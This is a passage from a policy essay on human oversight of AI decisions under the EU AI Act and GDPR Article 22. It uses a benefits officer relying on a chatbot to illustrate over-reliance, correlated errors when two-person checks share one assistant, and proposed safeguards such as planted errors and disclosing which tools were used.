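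Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

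### What the agency must do, and when

Article 26 requires the agency, as the organisation that uses the system, to follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The officer might argue that nobody with forty claims waiting and no time to read them has enough support. The agency must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell claimants that it uses the system in decisions about them. Under Article 27, a public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses such a system, and describe how it will carry out oversight.

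Almost none of this applies yet. Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to the benefits system from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them six days before that date, partly because the technical standards were late.

| High-risk system | Date from which Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's own list, such as benefits, hiring and remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
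| Products, or safety components of products, under certain EU product laws | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems whose design does not change significantly | Exempt, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 |

If the agency's system is in use before December 2027 and its design stays much the same, the officer may have to wait until August 2030 for these protections.

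The same regulation weakened a duty that could have covered her chatbot. Article 4 had required organisations to ensure that staff who work with any AI system understand AI well enough. Organisations now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, which an agency could arguably do with a short course.

### When a signature does not make a decision human

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent.

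An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign every decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained the method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

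The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender usually could not explain it.

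This reasoning applies well to the recommending system. If officers approve nearly every recommendation, the recommendation may legally count as the decision, regardless of who signs the letter. The agency would then need a law that authorises automated decisions and protects claimants.

It could also apply to the private chatbot. Suppose the officer pastes the man's file into it, asks whether to stop his payments and copies the answer into the letter. The chatbot has processed his personal data automatically, and he loses his income because of its answer. It makes no difference to him that she opened the chatbot on her own initiative.

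The argument is weaker if the chatbot only summarises the file. A summary that omits the hospital letter may determine the outcome in practice, but it gives her no score or verdict to draw on. She weighs the evidence herself, so a court might treat the result as a human decision based on poor information.

Even if the chatbot had given a verdict, the man would struggle to prove his case. The German court could point to a pattern of refusals, but the benefits agency has no record of what the chatbot advised or how often the officer agreed. Responsibility is also less clear. SCHUFA produced scores for lenders to use, whereas the chatbot's provider may not know that the chatbot's answer decided a benefits claim, so the agency would be the more likely defendant.

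If he won, a person might make a new decision. That person could use the same chatbot, and Article 22 does not specify how a human reviewer should think.

### Rules for the system, but few for the overseer's tools

The AI Act has the same gap. The agency must keep the recommending system's logs and tell claimants about that system. Article 26 also lets the agency organise its own resources when it carries out the maker's oversight measures. An agency could comply with these rules without knowing that its officers use chatbots. Under Gaube and colleagues' framework, by contrast, the agency should document the chatbot as an oversight tool.

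The Act might still apply to the officer's chatbot. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes such uses. On this reading, the chatbot might need human oversight too. The obvious person to provide it is the officer, but she would then be overseeing a tool she relies on to do her own checking.

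Another possibility is to treat the two systems as one. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) do this when several systems form part of a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision. That would probably cover a chatbot that the agency built into its claims software. A chatbot that the officer opens in a separate window is harder to classify, because nobody configured the two systems to work together.

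The most practical solution may be for the maker to instruct agencies not to let overseers use an assistant that runs on the same model as the system they oversee. Article 26 would oblige the agency to take measures to follow that instruction. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, and a maker can easily foresee that busy officers will paste recommendations into a chatbot. However, nothing clearly requires the maker to write the instruction.

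Both sets of guidelines are drafts, and the final versions will not be binding. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. Those would be a natural place to specify what an overseer's own tools may do.

### Two officers and one assistant

The two-person rule shows most clearly what the Act leaves out, because it does not address whether both people rely on the same AI. Suppose a face-recognition system, used where the law allows it, matches a visitor to a public building with a man banned for violence. Two trained officers check the match in separate rooms, without knowing each other's decision. Each shows the two photographs to the same AI assistant, which tells both officers that the faces belong to one person.

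In an invented example, each officer working alone wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both confirm only 1% of them. (The real figure would be higher, because some pairs of faces are hard for everyone.)

Now suppose the assistant wrongly endorses 10% of false matches. Each officer confirms 82% of those and 2% of the other false matches. Each still confirms 10% of false matches overall, so testing either officer alone would reveal no change. But the share that both officers confirm is now about 6.8%, nearly seven times as high as before, and the assistant wrongly endorsed almost all of these matches.

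The officers have arguably obeyed the letter of Article 14, since two competent people verified the match separately. A court could object that "separately" is meant to stop one mistake from passing both checks, and that an officer who repeats an assistant's answer has not verified anything. That seems the better reading. But the Act does not mention shared tools, and the officers need not record that they used one.

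### Does a duty of oversight do more harm than good?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) was an early and influential case against such duties. Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He thinks the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems without controlling them, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause. Green would require agencies to show in advance that a system suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed oversight. The public would then have to approve the plan through a democratic process.

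Recent critics add that the problem can get worse with time. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must constantly authorise an AI agent's next step stop looking closely at what they approve. They also warn that, because companies train models on human feedback, poor oversight could shape the future systems that people have to oversee.

*Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* (Yang and Ma, 2026) describes professionals who drift into neighbouring fields where they cannot tell good reasoning from bad. A benefits officer, for example, may know the rules on missed appointments thoroughly but not whether a hospital letter implies a recovery of one week or three months. Yang and Ma propose that the assistant intervene more outside the user's expertise. In their pilot, models adjusted their interventions to the user profile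 they received, but the study did not test whether this improved anyone's decisions. The officer would also have to give the provider a profile of her weaknesses, which an unscrupulous provider could exploit.

The AI Act partly answers Green's charge that human oversight legitimizes flawed systems. Under the European Commission's draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a listed use is high-risk, so an agency cannot escape the other requirements, such as accuracy, by adding an officer. Article 14 also presents oversight mainly as a safeguard against risks that remain after the maker has met those requirements. The law therefore does not treat the officer as a substitute for a sound system, though a government under criticism may still present the officer as one.

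Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight often fails and may sometimes be impossible for people to perform, but they argue that it can work if organisations design it in layers. One person checks individual outputs, others look for patterns across many cases, and compliance staff enforce the rules. Someone who studied a year of claims might notice that the system often stops payments to people who were in hospital, even if every officer had missed the letters. This is a good answer to critics who picture a lone reviewer, but it would be less reassuring if the person studying the patterns relied on the same chatbot as the officers.

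Green disagrees with Gaube and colleagues mainly over what an agency should have to prove before it relies on a reviewer. Green does not want unsupervised algorithms, and Gaube and colleagues do not defend token reviewers. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but sets no test for this. A regulator could adopt much of Green's position by asking an agency to measure how often the officer misses errors with the tools she actually uses.

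### Safeguards and what they cost

Having overseers record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer is meant to keep that answer from anchoring them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think, including having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's explanation, but did not eliminate it, and participants liked the most effective designs least.

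If the officer wrote down her first judgment, the agency could also see how often she changes her mind and whether she is right to do so. For the record to be useful, she would have to write it before opening the chatbot as well as before seeing the recommendation.

The main drawback of requiring a first judgment is the time it takes. If a file takes 15 minutes to read, forty files take ten hours. To save time, the agency could require one only for a random sample of claims and for every claim in which it might stop someone's income. The requirement may also reduce accuracy, because people who have committed themselves to a view can be slow to accept good advice.

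The case for regular practice without AI rests mostly on the risk that people's unaided performance will decline. The two colonoscopy studies had conflicting results on whether this happens, and neither tested whether regular practice prevents it. The DeepMind fact-checkers improved with practice, which shows that people can build such skill but not how much practice they need to keep it.

Practice without AI can harm the people whom oversight protects if it uses live cases. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found fewer polyps without AI, so they could miss some on a day without it. A benefits agency can avoid this by giving officers closed claims whose correct outcome it knows. The practice then takes only staff time, perhaps an afternoon a month for each officer.

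**Planting known errors.** Reviewers of a reliable system see few failures, and people are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. To counter this, airports insert fictitious weapons into the X-ray images that baggage screeners see. An agency could likewise add claims with wrong recommendations to the officer's queue and tell her afterwards which she missed.

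Planted errors would give her feedback that her real cases seldom provide. Such feedback may have helped Shaw and Nave's paid participants. Planting one error a day would also give about a hundred in five months, enough to estimate her miss rate to within roughly ten percentage points.

The agency should take the planted errors from real mistakes that appeals have exposed. The chatbot may catch errors invented by staff more easily than errors it shares with the recommending system, so using invented ones would overstate how well the officer catches mistakes. Planting errors would add one file a day, require a reliable way to stop fictitious decisions from reaching claimants, and cause some resentment if managers use the results to punish people.

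An overseer could use an AI assistant from a different company than the one that provides the recommending system. The assistant would then not contain the provider's hidden instructions, and a faulty update by either company would be less likely to affect both tools. It is less certain that the assistant would catch more of the system's errors than one from the same company, because Goel and colleagues found that models from different developers also make overlapping mistakes, and nobody has tested the difference with human overseers.

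The agency would need to know which model each product uses and whether an update has changed it, because two companies may build their products on the same model. It would also have to pay for a second contract, and might have to accept a less accurate assistant. A tool that only quotes evidence and leaves the verdict to the officer, as the most helpful display in the DeepMind study did, may be a better buy than a second opinion from another company.

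The officer could note in each file which assistant and version she used, what she asked it to do, and whether its input included the recommendation. No direct evidence shows that this improves decisions, and warnings about bias did little to protect people who used slanted writing tools. The disclosure would mainly help other people. The man could cite it in his appeal, an auditor could look for errors that are more common with one product, and the agency could check whether both officers in a two-person check had used the same assistant.

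Writing the note takes a minute. Keeping the full conversations would be more useful to an auditor, but it would create a second store of claimants' medical details and a detailed record of how each officer works. Officers who expect to be punished for using a chatbot will leave it out of the file, so the agency would probably have to approve an AI assistant before it could expect honest answers.
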